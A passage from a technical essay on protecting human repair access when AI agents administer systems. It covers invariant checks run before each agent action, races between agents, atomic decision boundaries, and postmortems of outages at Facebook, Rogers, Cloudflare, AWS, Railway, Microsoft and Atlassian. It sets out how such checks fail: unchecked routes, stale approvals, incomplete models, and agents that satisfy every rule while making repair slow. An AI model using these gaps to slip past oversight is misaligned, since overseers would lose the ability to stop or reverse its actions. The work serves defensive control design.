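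Their experiments suggest that many practical cases are easier than the worst case. On a Pentium 4, the model checker NuSMV took 73 seconds on a random example with 25 roles and 79 rules, while a logic-programming tool ran out of memory. In another example, with 100 roles and 250 rules, neither tool produced an answer using the full set of rules. Discarding irrelevant rules left only 20, and both tools then finished in under a second.

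### The induction behind a pre-execution check

A check that runs before each command only needs to test whether that command would leak a right from the current table. Harrison and colleagues note that this test is easy. The hard problem is predicting where a long sequence of commands will lead, which the check doesn't need to do.

Let Inv(*s*) mean that the five invariants hold in state *s*, and let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* would produce. The check lets *a* run in *s* only if Inv(*T*(*s*, *a*)) is true. The argument is then an ordinary induction:

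- Inv(*s*₀) is true, because people verified it before they switched the agent on.
- Suppose Inv(*s*ₙ) is true. If the check accepts the next action, Inv(*s*ₙ₊₁) is true because the check has just tested it. If the check refuses, the state does not change, so the invariants still hold.

Inv is therefore true after any number of actions, in any order, whether the agent is careless, hostile or under an attacker's control. This does not contradict the 1976 theorem, because the check changes the system to make the harmful sequences impossible rather than predicting which sequences the system allows.

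Li and Tripunitara recommend the same practice for human administrators. A security officer analyses the state and rules that a proposed change would produce, and makes the change only if the required properties would still hold. The officer must also rule out bad states that other people could reach afterwards, which takes more than a one-step test. The extra analysis is worthwhile when those people's changes will not be checked.

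Because it tests one step at a time, the check will reject some harmless plans. Suppose the agent is authorized to replace E1 with a new emergency account. If it tries to disable E1 first, *N* would fall to 1 with the sign-in service down, so the check rejects that step even though the next one would have restored the count. The agent has to create and test the new account before it disables the old one. Most engineers would prefer that order anyway, since the agent might crash between the two steps.

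The check can enforce the guard invariant without solving the hard problem of calculating everything the agent could change after any number of further grants. It can simply refuse any action that would give an account or program under the agent's control direct permission to change a safeguard. By the same induction, the agent never gets such a permission, provided that everyone else's grants also go through the check. The company still has to know which programs the agent controls.

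### Where the induction can fail

The proof depends on four premises:

- Every change to the system goes through the check.
- The check reads the current state.
- The model includes every dependency that matters and predicts each action's effect correctly.
- Nothing except a checked action can break an invariant.

It is hard to send every change through the check, because administrators also work in the web console, a personnel system may disable the accounts of departing staff, and emergency accounts have to work when the check is down. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, specify how a system should grant an AI agent permission for one exact high-risk action. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish that every action goes through the check, a property called complete mediation. The design has to assume this, and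 also that the evidence is true and the action is executed faithfully.

A company can allow for unchecked routes by assuming the worst about them. If the personnel system can disable the three administrators' accounts, the check should compute *N* as if it already had. This leaves E1 and E2 in the example company, so the invariant fails as soon as one key is missing. The company must then either route the personnel system through the check or add a third emergency account.

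A sound check can give the wrong answer if its model is incomplete. Suppose the model lists two sites for the hardware keys, but somebody has moved both keys into one safe. The check would count two people who could still work during a sign-in failure, but if the safe's lock jammed, neither could. A drill in which staff fetch the keys would reveal the mistake.

The model must also predict what the action will do. A command to deactivate everyone who has signed in during the last half hour covers different people at 10:00 and at 10:05. Wu and colleagues require the agent to specify the action fully before it is checked, and the permission covers only that exact version. For this command, the agent would have to submit a list of named accounts.

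The premise about outside events will eventually fail, because people lose keys, staff resign and certificates expire. The check can't restore a lost key by refusing an action, so the company needs a margin. If each loss lowers *N* by at most one, a check that requires *k* + *m* people instead of *k* leaves at least *k* after *m* losses. With three emergency accounts, the example company could set the threshold at 3, so that losing one key would still leave two people with access during a sign-in failure. The check would then block an agent from disabling any emergency account.

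### A race between two agents

The state can also change after the check reads it and before the action runs. Suppose the company has added the third emergency account, E3, with its key at a third site. The threshold is 2, and the company relies on the check alone, so the agents still have access to the emergency accounts. Two agents are removing unused accounts at the same time.

| Event, in order | Emergency accounts working | *N* with the sign-in service down |
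|---|---|---|
| The check tests agent A's request to disable E1 and accepts it | E1, E2, E3 | 3 now, 2 predicted |
| The check tests agent B's request to disable E2 and accepts it | E1, E2, E3 | 3 now, 2 predicted |
| Agent A disables E1 | E2, E3 | 2 |
| Agent B disables E2 | E3 | 1 |

Both predictions were correct for the state the check had read. Each action would have been acceptable alone, but together they break the invariant.

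Protecting the emergency accounts would prevent this race, but agents must be able to disable ordinary accounts. At the original company, after one of the three administrators has left, an agent can disable one of the remaining two administrators' accounts and still leave two people able to make repairs when a hardware key is missing. If two agents each disable one, only one person can make those repairs. Races like this also occur without AI agents, and a stale check contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

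### Making the check and the change one step

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that no policy, however detailed, can keep a system from acting on an outdated approval while the decision and the action remain separate steps. The theorem assumes that some event could make a permitted action unacceptable, that the system can't delay or foresee such events, and that they can happen at any point between decision and action. The proof constructs a sequence in which the system approves an action, such an event happens, and the action runs even though the approval no longer applies. This sequence cannot occur in an atomic system, where decision and action form one indivisible step, because the event must come before or after both.

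The conclusion follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it is useful because it rules out some partial fixes. Testing again just before the action runs shortens the gap between test and action but does not close it. Reading live data from a shared store also leaves a gap. Fernandez classifies AWS's permission system, the policy language Cedar and the policy engine Open Policy Agent as non-atomic, because each makes a decision that a separate step carries out.

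Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, is partly atomic in this classification. Its admission check is closely tied to the writing of a single object, but another object that the decision depends on may change in the meantime. E1 and E2 have this problem. If the platform put a version number on each account and rejected changes based on an old version, both agents would still succeed, because they change different accounts. The version number has to cover the whole set of accounts with repair rights. If agents A and B then both read version 41, agent A's change would raise it to 42, the platform would reject agent B's change as out of date, and a new check would refuse it.

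A lock works too, if every program and person takes it before the check and keeps it until the change has taken effect. Fernandez also accepts a single database transaction that contains both the decision and the action, but this is safe only if the transaction is serialisable, meaning that the result must match some order in which the transactions ran one at a time. Many databases also offer a mode called snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads its own frozen copy of the data. In that mode, two transactions could each see three emergency accounts, disable different ones and both complete.

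Customers of a cloud platform usually can't rewrite its database, but they can send all administrative changes through a single queue that checks and completes each change before starting the next. The queue slows work down, and anyone who uses the console directly bypasses it. A company can also decide beforehand which agent may disable which accounts. If it has three emergency accounts and must keep at least two, it can give a single agent the right to disable one named account, so that two agents can't each disable a different account at the same time and leave too few.

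The problem remains even when a person approves each request. An administrator who approves agent A's request at 9:00 is judging the state at that moment, and a colleague may approve agent B's request a minute later. Fernandez shows that an approval keeps the guarantee only if the system tests the state again and runs the approved action in one indivisible step. The second test matters most for requests that wait overnight for an answer.

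Wu and colleagues tested part of such a mechanism. Their system issues single-use permissions and checks the conditions again when a permission is used. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The system kept its data in the memory of a small test program, so the result is weak evidence about a distributed cloud service. The trials also tested a different race from the one above, where agents A and B would have separate single-use permissions. The system would catch that conflict only if the check at the time of use covered all the emergency accounts and happened in a single step with the change.

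### What refusing bad actions cannot secure

Even a perfect check guarantees only that repair remains possible. An agent can keep every invariant true while making repair slow or expensive.

Suppose the company's three emergency accounts are out of the agent's reach, and the agent reviews the three administrators' roles for excess privilege. It splits their powers so that no administrator has full repair rights. The access invariant still holds, because three people have those rights through the emergency accounts, or two if a key is missing. But every serious repair now requires someone to travel to a safe and fetch a key.

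Li and colleagues account for part of this burden in their resiliency policies, which can limit the size of a team. In their office example, if any one person is away, two of the others can still release the funds together, but nobody can do it alone. Without a limit on team size, a company could satisfy the policy even if a repair needed ten people to act together.

The number of changes also matters. If an agent makes 5,000 small edits, each harmless and properly logged, a person who needs a minute to review and reverse each one will take more than ten working days. The company's vault keeps backups for 14 days, so if staff take four days to notice the problem, the vault may delete some of the backups they need before they finish. The check would have allowed every edit unless its model included the growing repair time.

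A check can limit this repair work if the company expresses the limit as a condition on the state. The check could refuse further edits once 480 await human review, which is one working day of repair at a minute per edit. It could also require at least one person to have repair rights through an ordinary account. Such limits are crude, because some edits take seconds to undo and others take a week, but they are much easier to compute than the shortest possible repair.

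A check on actions cannot catch an agent that fails to act. If the agent is supposed to renew the certificate that E1 needs and never does, the check has no command to refuse, and E1 stops working when the certificate expires. The company needs a separate monitor that recomputes *N* as time passes and alerts people while they can still sign in.

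## Outages in which the people who could repair the system lost access

A check can protect a repair path only if it accounts for everything the path depends on. Several large technology companies have discovered during an outage that their repair tools depended on the system that had failed. No AI agent caused these outages, but most began with automation or a routine change, the sort of work that companies now hand to agents.

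Engineers call this a circular dependency. If they must sign in to repair the network, and the sign-in service runs on that network, a network failure can lock them out of the tools they need to fix it. Each dependency is usually reasonable. A company puts its repair tools behind the sign-in service to keep thieves out, and runs that service on its own network because it knows the network well. The circular dependency is easy to miss because it does no harm while everything works.

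An outage at a provider can shut out the provider's engineers, who could otherwise fix the fault. It can also shut out its customers' administrators, who could otherwise protect their own systems, for example by moving traffic to another provider.

### Repair tools that ran on the broken network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the fibre network that connects its data centres. According to Facebook, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected every data centre instead. The company's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug.

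The failure then spread to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but with the whole backbone down, the servers withdrew their addresses and became unreachable, although they were still running.

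Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the company's network, which was down. The out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages needed DNS, so they had also stopped working. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* puts the start at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and the end that evening.

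Facebook also had to restart services carefully, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. It had practised for this in drills that take a whole data centre or region offline, but had never run a drill for losing the backbone.

Facebook concluded that the strict security was worth the slower recovery, because the security helps every day and such outages should be rare. This is a good argument for strong locks on data centres, since an intruder with access to the routers could do more damage than a day's outage. The argument is weaker for the out-of-band network, which is meant to work when the main network does not. An out-of-band network can require strong proof of identity without sharing any equipment with the backbone.

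The audit tool checked commands before they ran, and the company had no other safeguard when it failed. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that this was negligent because all tools have bugs and no single act should have such consequences. That seems right for commands that can disconnect everything at once. A second safeguard could limit each command to part of the backbone, so that engineers would still have a way in if the audit tool missed a mistake.

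Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had a similar failure on 8 July 2022 and took much longer to find the cause. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review found that Rogers staff deleted a filter while tidying the configuration of some routers. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed to the core of the network. The core routers had no overload limit of their own and began to crash within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

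The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the core network that failed, so remote staff could not reach the failed routers. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff also used Rogers for their phones and home internet, so they struggled to call each other. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and nearly five hours passed before the company sent SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites.

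Staff then investigated the wrong change. They had made several changes that night and could not read the error logs on the failed routers, so they needed about 14 hours to identify the deleted filter. Service returned gradually, and the outage ended at 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the deletion. If staff had been able to read an audit record of the night's changes without the core network, the search would probably have been shorter.

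Rogers initially rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. Its scoring algorithm lowered the risk rating after earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase it rated the deletion of the filter as low risk, so the change did not require laboratory testing or senior approval. A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by relaxing its checks after a hundred harmless edits, even though the next edit might affect something different.

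### Login pages that needed the failing product

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, whose owners configure the service through an online dashboard. It builds many of its products on top of one another. One of them, Workers KV, is a data store that other Cloudflare products use for configuration and sign-in. On 12 June 2025, the storage behind Workers KV failed.

Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, describe what happened to the three ways of signing in to the dashboard:

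- Password sign-in failed because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for distinguishing people from bots, which was unavailable.
- Signing in with a Google account failed because that route used Workers KV.
- Company single sign-on failed because it went through Cloudflare Access, a product that also reads from Workers KV.

One fault closed all three routes, so an administrator would have been wrong to count them as separate. Most people who had already signed in also lost the dashboard. The outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare's engineers started moving critical data to other storage, but service returned when the outside cloud provider hosting part of the original storage recovered. Hartman and Desai do not name the provider. Google Cloud had a worldwide outage that day, and ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, lists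 Cloudflare among the affected services.

Two other safeguards failed because they depended on Workers KV. The emergency override for disconnecting a device in WARP, the program that routes employees' devices through Cloudflare, stopped working. Remote command-line sessions that were already open failed to save their command logs. A single fault therefore broke both the access invariant and the audit invariant.

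Programs had much less trouble than people because Cloudflare's API and sign-in with service tokens kept working. An AI agent with a service token could have kept changing a customer's settings for two and a half hours while the customer's administrators could not open the dashboard to stop it. Companies should therefore test whether they can revoke an agent's access when the dashboard is down. One solution is to keep an administrator's token in a safe with written instructions, although anyone who steals the token can use it too.

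Five months later, a change to access permissions caused a larger outage. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that engineers changed a database at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of tables they already had implicit access to. With these extra details visible, a query used to build a configuration file for detecting bots returned duplicate rows. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 entries in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software crashed.

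This change would have passed a check of permissions alone, because it locked nobody out and gave the right accounts the right access. Another program caused the damage when it read the longer list, and a model of only the access control system would not have included that program.

Most customers who had not already signed in were locked out of the dashboard from 11:30 to 13:10 because Turnstile and Workers KV were failing again. They had trouble a second time from 14:40 to 15:30, when the backlog of people trying to sign in overloaded the dashboard. A repair path must therefore have enough capacity for everyone who tries to use it after an outage.

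Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and for a while some versions were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. At about 13:05 the engineers let Workers KV and Access bypass the latest version of the failing software, which reduced the damage. They installed a good file by 14:30, and all services were normal at 17:06.

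According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security systems also kept the company's staff from the tools they needed during the November outage and a shorter one on 5 December, and circular dependencies slowed them further. Before then, only a handful of people could use the company's emergency routes, which gave access to few tools.

In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had listed the tools its engineers need to see, debug and change the network, and had built backup authorisation for 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using the backup routes on 7 April. The company also began releasing most configuration changes gradually and keeping the last working configuration when a new file is unreadable. It says this work would have prevented both outages.

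The drill is better evidence than a written plan because trying an emergency route shows whether it works. It is weaker evidence than a real outage, when nobody chooses the time or knows which components have failed. Cloudflare's report of the drill gives no recovery times and mentions no failed routes. By giving more people emergency access, the company has also accepted a higher risk of theft in exchange for faster repair.

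### The stale check at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the AWS outage of October 2025 to a race between two copies of the same program, much like the earlier example of two agents disabling accounts. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that DynamoDB's domain names should point to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and apply the plans.

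1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It began to apply the plan but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applied one of the newer plans everywhere and then started to clear away plans that were much older.
4. Enactor A finally reached the main DynamoDB name for AWS's Northern Virginia region and replaced B's newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
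5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age, although that plan was now in force.

The name then pointed to no machines. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

AWS ran several Enactors so that the failure of one would not stop updates, but this also made the race possible. Each update was a single transaction, which prevented two Enactors from mixing their plans. However, the Enactors checked a plan's age before the transactions rather than within them, which is the gap that Fernandez's theorem describes. AWS could have closed this gap by making each transaction fail unless the plan was still newer than the one in force.

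Faults of this type are fairly common. Mytton cites a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud in which timing bugs made up 13% of the bugs behind production incidents. Many of these timing bugs involved conflicting access to stored data.

The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. From 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m., several classes of customer had trouble signing in to the AWS console:

- People using IAM user accounts, which a customer creates inside its own AWS account, had more sign-in failures than usual.
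- Companies that had set up AWS's central sign-in service, Identity Center, in Northern Virginia could not sign in through it.
- People using root credentials got errors when they tried to open the console in regions outside Northern Virginia. So did staff whose company sign-in service sent them through AWS's general sign-in address.

An AWS account owner's root credential has more power than any other in the account, so it is the obvious last resort when ordinary sign-in fails. In this outage, it shared a dependency with the sign-in methods it was supposed to replace. A database fault in Virginia could have stopped a company from managing its servers through the console, even if they were all in Europe.

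Customers also could not open, read or update AWS support cases from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies information about customers' accounts sent it invalid responses, which caused it to block legitimate customers. AWS had built a bypass for when that system's responses failed, but the bypass did not cover invalid responses. A company testing an emergency route should therefore send it invalid responses as well as switch off the services it uses.

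AWS's engineers fared better than its customers. By 12:38 a.m. they had traced the fault to DNS, and by 1:15 a.m. temporary fixes had restored some internal connections and repaired important internal tools. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. The system that starts new virtual servers then became overloaded, and AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so the outage did not end until 2:20 p.m. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

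### One suspended account at Railway

Railway runs other companies' applications on Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account, and Railway's dashboard, API and databases stopped working. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as a mistake and part of an automated action that affected many accounts.

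Having more administrators would not have helped Railway, because only Google could lift the suspension. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and contacted its account manager, and Google restored access at 22:29. Railway gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension but also says its monitors detected failures at 22:10, so the account was unavailable for between nine and 19 minutes.

The service took about eight hours to restore. After Google returned the account, the virtual servers, disks and networks still had to recover separately. The disks were ready at 23:54, and the network was carrying traffic again at 01:38. GitHub, which many of Railway's users sign in through, then limited the large number of requests from Railway and temporarily blocked some of those users. By 06:14 the service was stable enough for Railway's engineers to move from repair to monitoring.

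Applications on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but customers could not reach them either. The machines that direct incoming traffic look up each application's location in a control plane that ran only on Google Cloud. When their saved copies of those locations expired, these machines could no longer find the applications. Railway had tested this control plane against the loss of several machines, but those tests would not have revealed a problem with the account that all the machines belonged to.

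InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* adds that customers could not reach their database backups, because they needed the dashboard or the programming interface to retrieve them, and both were down. The deletion invariant would have held, since the copies still existed, but a customer trying to move to another provider that night could not have used them.

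Railway's outage shows the risk the small company in the running example takes by leaving its cloud platform off the list of components. The company can reduce this risk by keeping copies of its data and access rules with a second provider, along with a phone number for someone who can reverse a suspension.

### A bypass built before the outage

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 was a failure of access control itself, and it was much shorter in most places because engineers had prepared a way to bypass the faulty code. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, a system called Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and within usage limits. On 29 May Google added a new check to this system. The new code could not handle missing values, but nothing triggered it at first.

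At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy record with blank fields entered the system, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again. ThousandEyes found that Google could still verify who users were but could not determine what they were allowed to do. For example, requests for Spotify repeatedly came back as unauthorised.

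The new check came with what Google calls a red button, a switch that turns off that part of Service Control. Staff were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had the button ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In one of the largest regions, which serves the central United States, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

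The red button worked because engineers could use it while Service Control was down, and because it switched off only one new check and left the rest of the authorisation system in place. Google's status page, however, ran on the affected infrastructure, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google afterwards promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This is reasonable for a usage limit, where the worst result is that some customers use too much, but it would be dangerous for a permission check, because an attacker could get in by crashing it. Cloudflare Access refuses access when it cannot read its rules, which is how it locked out legitimate users in June. Emergency accounts are a good compromise, because they let a few people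 in while the system continues to refuse everyone else.

A backup can work as designed and still be useless, as in a more recent failure at a Google data centre in Britain. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the site lost its mains supply at 06:53 on 20 October 2026. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. They ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which were measuring a live cable on the far side of an open circuit breaker. Both therefore registered a healthy supply, and neither started the generators.

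Staff tried to transfer the site to another supply by remote command, but the control system blocked them because of the same false reading. They switched to a standby supply instead, and power returned at 07:54. By then the batteries had run out, and the disruption to customers lasted just over six hours. Any check on administrative actions could likewise block a repair that people need. People therefore need a way to override the check, and the guard invariant requires that the agent cannot use this override.

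### Independent routes and the number of administrators

The table lists the dependency that closed people's usual route in each outage of a company's services, including Google Cloud's as a contrast.

| Outage | Dependency that failed | How people regained control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Backbone and DNS, used by staff tools | Engineers went to the data centres | Late morning to evening |
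| Rogers, 2022 | Core network, used for management and staff phones | Staff travelled to sites and used rival networks | 14 hours to find the cause, about 26 in all |
| Cloudflare, June 2025 | Workers KV, behind three login routes | The outside storage recovered | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Service Control, which authorised customers' requests | Engineers used a switch built in advance | 40 minutes to apply, up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover |
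| AWS, October 2025 | DynamoDB's DNS entry, behind several login routes | Engineers restored connections by hand | 1 hour 34 minutes for console sign-in |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Turnstile and Workers KV, behind the login page | Engineers bypassed the failing software | 1 hour 40 minutes, then another 50 minutes |
| Railway, 2026 | One Google Cloud account | Google lifted the suspension | Minutes for the account, about 8 hours for the service |

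More administrators would not have reopened any of these routes. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company has *n* administrators, each of whom is unavailable with probability *q*, independently of the others. They all use one sign-in service, which is down with probability *c*. The probability that nobody can make repairs is

*L* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

If, for illustration, *c* is 0.001 (about nine hours a year) and *q* is 0.1, then *L* is about 0.002 with three administrators, so nobody can make repairs for about 18 hours a year. Hiring seven more reduces this to about nine hours. Further hiring cannot reduce it below that, because *L* is never less than *c*.

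If the company keeps its three administrators and adds one emergency account that does not use the sign-in service, *L* falls to 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or less than an hour a year, even if that account is unusable 5% of the time. One independent route therefore reduces *L* far more than seven additional administrators would. But if the emergency account has an unnoticed dependency on the same sign-in service, *L* rises to about 0.001, and the account helps little more than the extra administrators would have.

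The access invariant already accounts for this, because adding administrators who use the same route does not raise the lowest value of *N*. But the outages suggest that companies leave important components off the list because those components do not look like part of access control. Cloudflare's login page needed a bot test, Rogers' engineers needed their own company's phone network, and Railway needed its Google account to stay in good standing. Two identical controllers should count as one component if the same bad reading can cause errors in both.

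The invariant also needs a time limit. Facebook's engineers could always have travelled to the data centres, so *N* never fell to zero, but the service was still down for most of a day. Let *N*(*s*, *c*, *t*) be the number of people who can start using their repair rights within time *t* after component *c* fails. The company then requires *N*(*s*, *c*, *t*) ≥ *k* for a delay *t* that it can tolerate. For the small company, a hardware key at a site two hours away counts if *t* is three hours but not if it is one.

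Once a company has recorded what each repair tool needs, a program can search for circular dependencies. It starts from the tool for repairing a component and traces everything that tool needs, directly or indirectly. If all the routes lead back to the broken component, people cannot repair it. The search is fast even for a large company, but it misses any circle that includes an unrecorded dependency.

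Staff can find the other circular dependencies through drills, in which they switch off a component, or pretend to, and try to repair it by the emergency route. Xona Partners concluded from Rogers' missing backup connections that the company had not thoroughly practised its disaster plan. Drills also need repeating after changes, because an agent could create a circular dependency without touching an administrator's account. For example, an agent told to tidy up scattered documents might move the instructions for the emergency accounts into the company wiki, which staff can open only through the sign-in service.

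### The limits of postmortems as evidence

Most of this evidence comes from postmortems, the reports that organisations write after their own incidents. A detailed postmortem is good evidence that a certain chain of failures can happen, especially when it embarrasses the company. Cloudflare, for example, had little reason to say that its own security kept its engineers out unless it was true. Postmortems are weaker evidence about blame, because the company chooses what to explain.

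The Rogers outage is the only one here for which outsiders examined the company's explanation in depth. Futuriom's *Rogers Comes Clean on July 8 Outage* (2022) quotes Rogers as telling the regulator that differences between its two router manufacturers were "at the heart of the outage". Xona Partners disagreed. It found that many operators combine these two makes without trouble, and it called the missing safeguards an oversight by Rogers. Its review also reported the falling risk score, which is probably more useful to other companies than the findings about routers.

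Even that review relied mainly on Rogers' own answers and on meetings with its staff, and the published version has many redactions, including much of the timeline. The follow-up also depends on the company. CRTC's *General Information* lists a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it has fully implemented all the measures Xona recommended.

Only the companies could supply the facts missing from the other cases. Many news reports said that Facebook's engineers could not get into the data centres, but Facebook says only that getting them in took extra time. Facebook also declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the audit tool. InfoQ reported that Google had not said publicly why it suspended Railway.

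Published postmortems also overrepresent severe outages. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) looked for incident reports detailed enough to test whether language models can diagnose failures. They praised AWS's reports but left them out because there were only 17. They rejected three other providers because most of those providers' reports lacked detail about causes and repairs. Even among the five providers they kept, many reports contained little more than a statement that the problem was over.

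Postmortems rarely cover near misses. If an administrator is locked out, fetches a hardware key from a safe and fixes the fault in ten minutes, the company has no outage to explain. Emergency accounts may therefore work much more often than postmortems suggest. But a small firm that locks itself out for a week may never disclose it. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

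*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) draws on news stories and postmortems about 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Almost half the services averaged at least three reported outages a year, and the actual rates may be higher because companies do not report every outage. The researchers found that many outages happened despite backup equipment because the system did not detect the failure, did not switch over correctly or had a spare that did not work.

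In *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues examined a year of reports from cloud operators. Configuration errors were the leading cause they could identify, and led by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions. Management systems were among the services that failed most often, along with computing and networks. These findings support checking configuration changes before they run and planning for the loss of the control plane.

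The ranking of causes is uncertain because Talluri and colleagues had to exclude 122 events, nearly 46%, for which the operators gave no cause. They also left AWS out of this comparison because it gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. If operators explain configuration errors more readily than other faults, the true share of such errors is lower than the reported one. Operators and users also disagreed about what counted as a failure. In one comparison, only two of the four major problems that AWS reported matched a rise in users' complaints.

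Neither study reports how often the people responsible for repairs lose access, which is the frequency that matters most here. Gunawi and colleagues recorded each outage's cause, effects, duration and repair, but had no category for whether engineers could still reach their tools. They put failed user logins in the same category as failed payments, as failures of an essential operation. Researchers could fill this gap by recording, for each incident, whether the usual repair route worked, which emergency route staff tried and how long it took them to get in. To include near misses, they would need companies' private incident records.

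## Outages in which automation deleted keys, accounts, data or logs

Administrators who can still sign in may find that what they need to repair has been deleted, or that no record shows what changed. In the cases below, software destroyed keys, customers' sites, network settings or logs while using permissions it was meant to have. None of the software was an AI agent, but most of it was doing routine cleanup, such as removing old keys and retired apps, that companies now also give to agents. The cases therefore show which mistakes the deletion and audit invariants would have stopped.

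### A signing key that should have stayed

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), since renamed Entra ID, signs its tokens with secret keys. It publishes details of the keys in a list that applications use to check whether a token is genuine. An automated system regularly removes keys that are no longer in use. In early 2021, Microsoft kept one key marked "retain" for longer than usual because a complex migration between clouds needed it. Microsoft's preliminary analysis, relayed in *Notification* (Turscak, 2021), found that a bug made the automation ignore the mark. The automation removed the key at 19:00 UTC on 15 March.

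As applications fetched the new list, they stopped accepting tokens signed with that key. People had trouble signing in to Teams, Office, Xbox Live and the Azure portal, where administrators configure cloud services. Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but applications save their own copies and refresh them at different times. Some storage services did not recover until 09:25 the next day, more than 14 hours after the removal. A backup sign-in system could issue tokens, but it didn't help because applications still needed the damaged list to check them.

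At the time, Microsoft had safety checks for adding keys, but those for removing keys were still in progress and due by the middle of the year. Covering removal first would seem better for preventing lockouts, because an extra key rarely stops anyone from signing in.

The deletion invariant would have allowed the removal, since Microsoft still had the old list and could restore it. The access invariant would have refused it if the check's model listed the key as something administrators need to sign in. A simpler rule against removing any key marked "retain" would also have worked, but only if its code were separate from the automation's, because a check with the same bug would also have ignored the mark.

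### Valid identifiers for the wrong objects

According to Atlassian (2022), which makes the work-tracking program Jira, a script it ran on 5 April 2022 deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses. The script was meant to remove an old app from the sites, but the team that requested the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to.

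The company had taken reasonable precautions, but none of them tested the identifiers:

- Reviewers checked which API the script called and how it made the call.
- The test system did not contain the sites, so a test there could not reveal the mistake.
- A first run on 30 real sites succeeded because staff had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding.
- Monitoring raised no alarm because the script used the standard deletion process.

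A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script started, while it was still deleting sites. Engineers did not connect the report with the script until 52 minutes after it had finished.

Atlassian kept backups that nobody could alter for 30 days, but it had never restored a large batch of sites. Its first method took about 70 steps and gave each site new identifiers, so staff had to replace the old ones throughout the site's data. Restoring every customer this way would have taken three weeks. Engineers devised a faster method that kept the old identifiers. Some customers waited up to 14 days, and the last regained their sites on 18 April. Atlassian says it ultimately lost no more than five minutes of data per customer, although it restored 57 customers partly from older backups and had to recover the rest of their data later.

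The script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details, so for days Atlassian could not reach many of the people affected. They could not easily reach Atlassian either, because its support form required a valid site address. Recovering from an outage can therefore require the customer contact list, so the company needs a copy outside the system that might fail.

The deletion invariant would have allowed all 883 deletions, because a protected copy of each site existed. The 30-day hold was long enough to restore the sites, but with the 14-day vault of the small company in the running example and Atlassian's original restoration method, the backups would have expired before staff finished. A company should therefore base *T*hold on the time needed to repair the largest deletion its software could cause, which may be much longer than the time to restore one object.

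If the API had required the caller to specify the type of object to delete as well as its identifier, a check could have rejected the script's request, because the type would have been "app" but the identifier belonged to a site.

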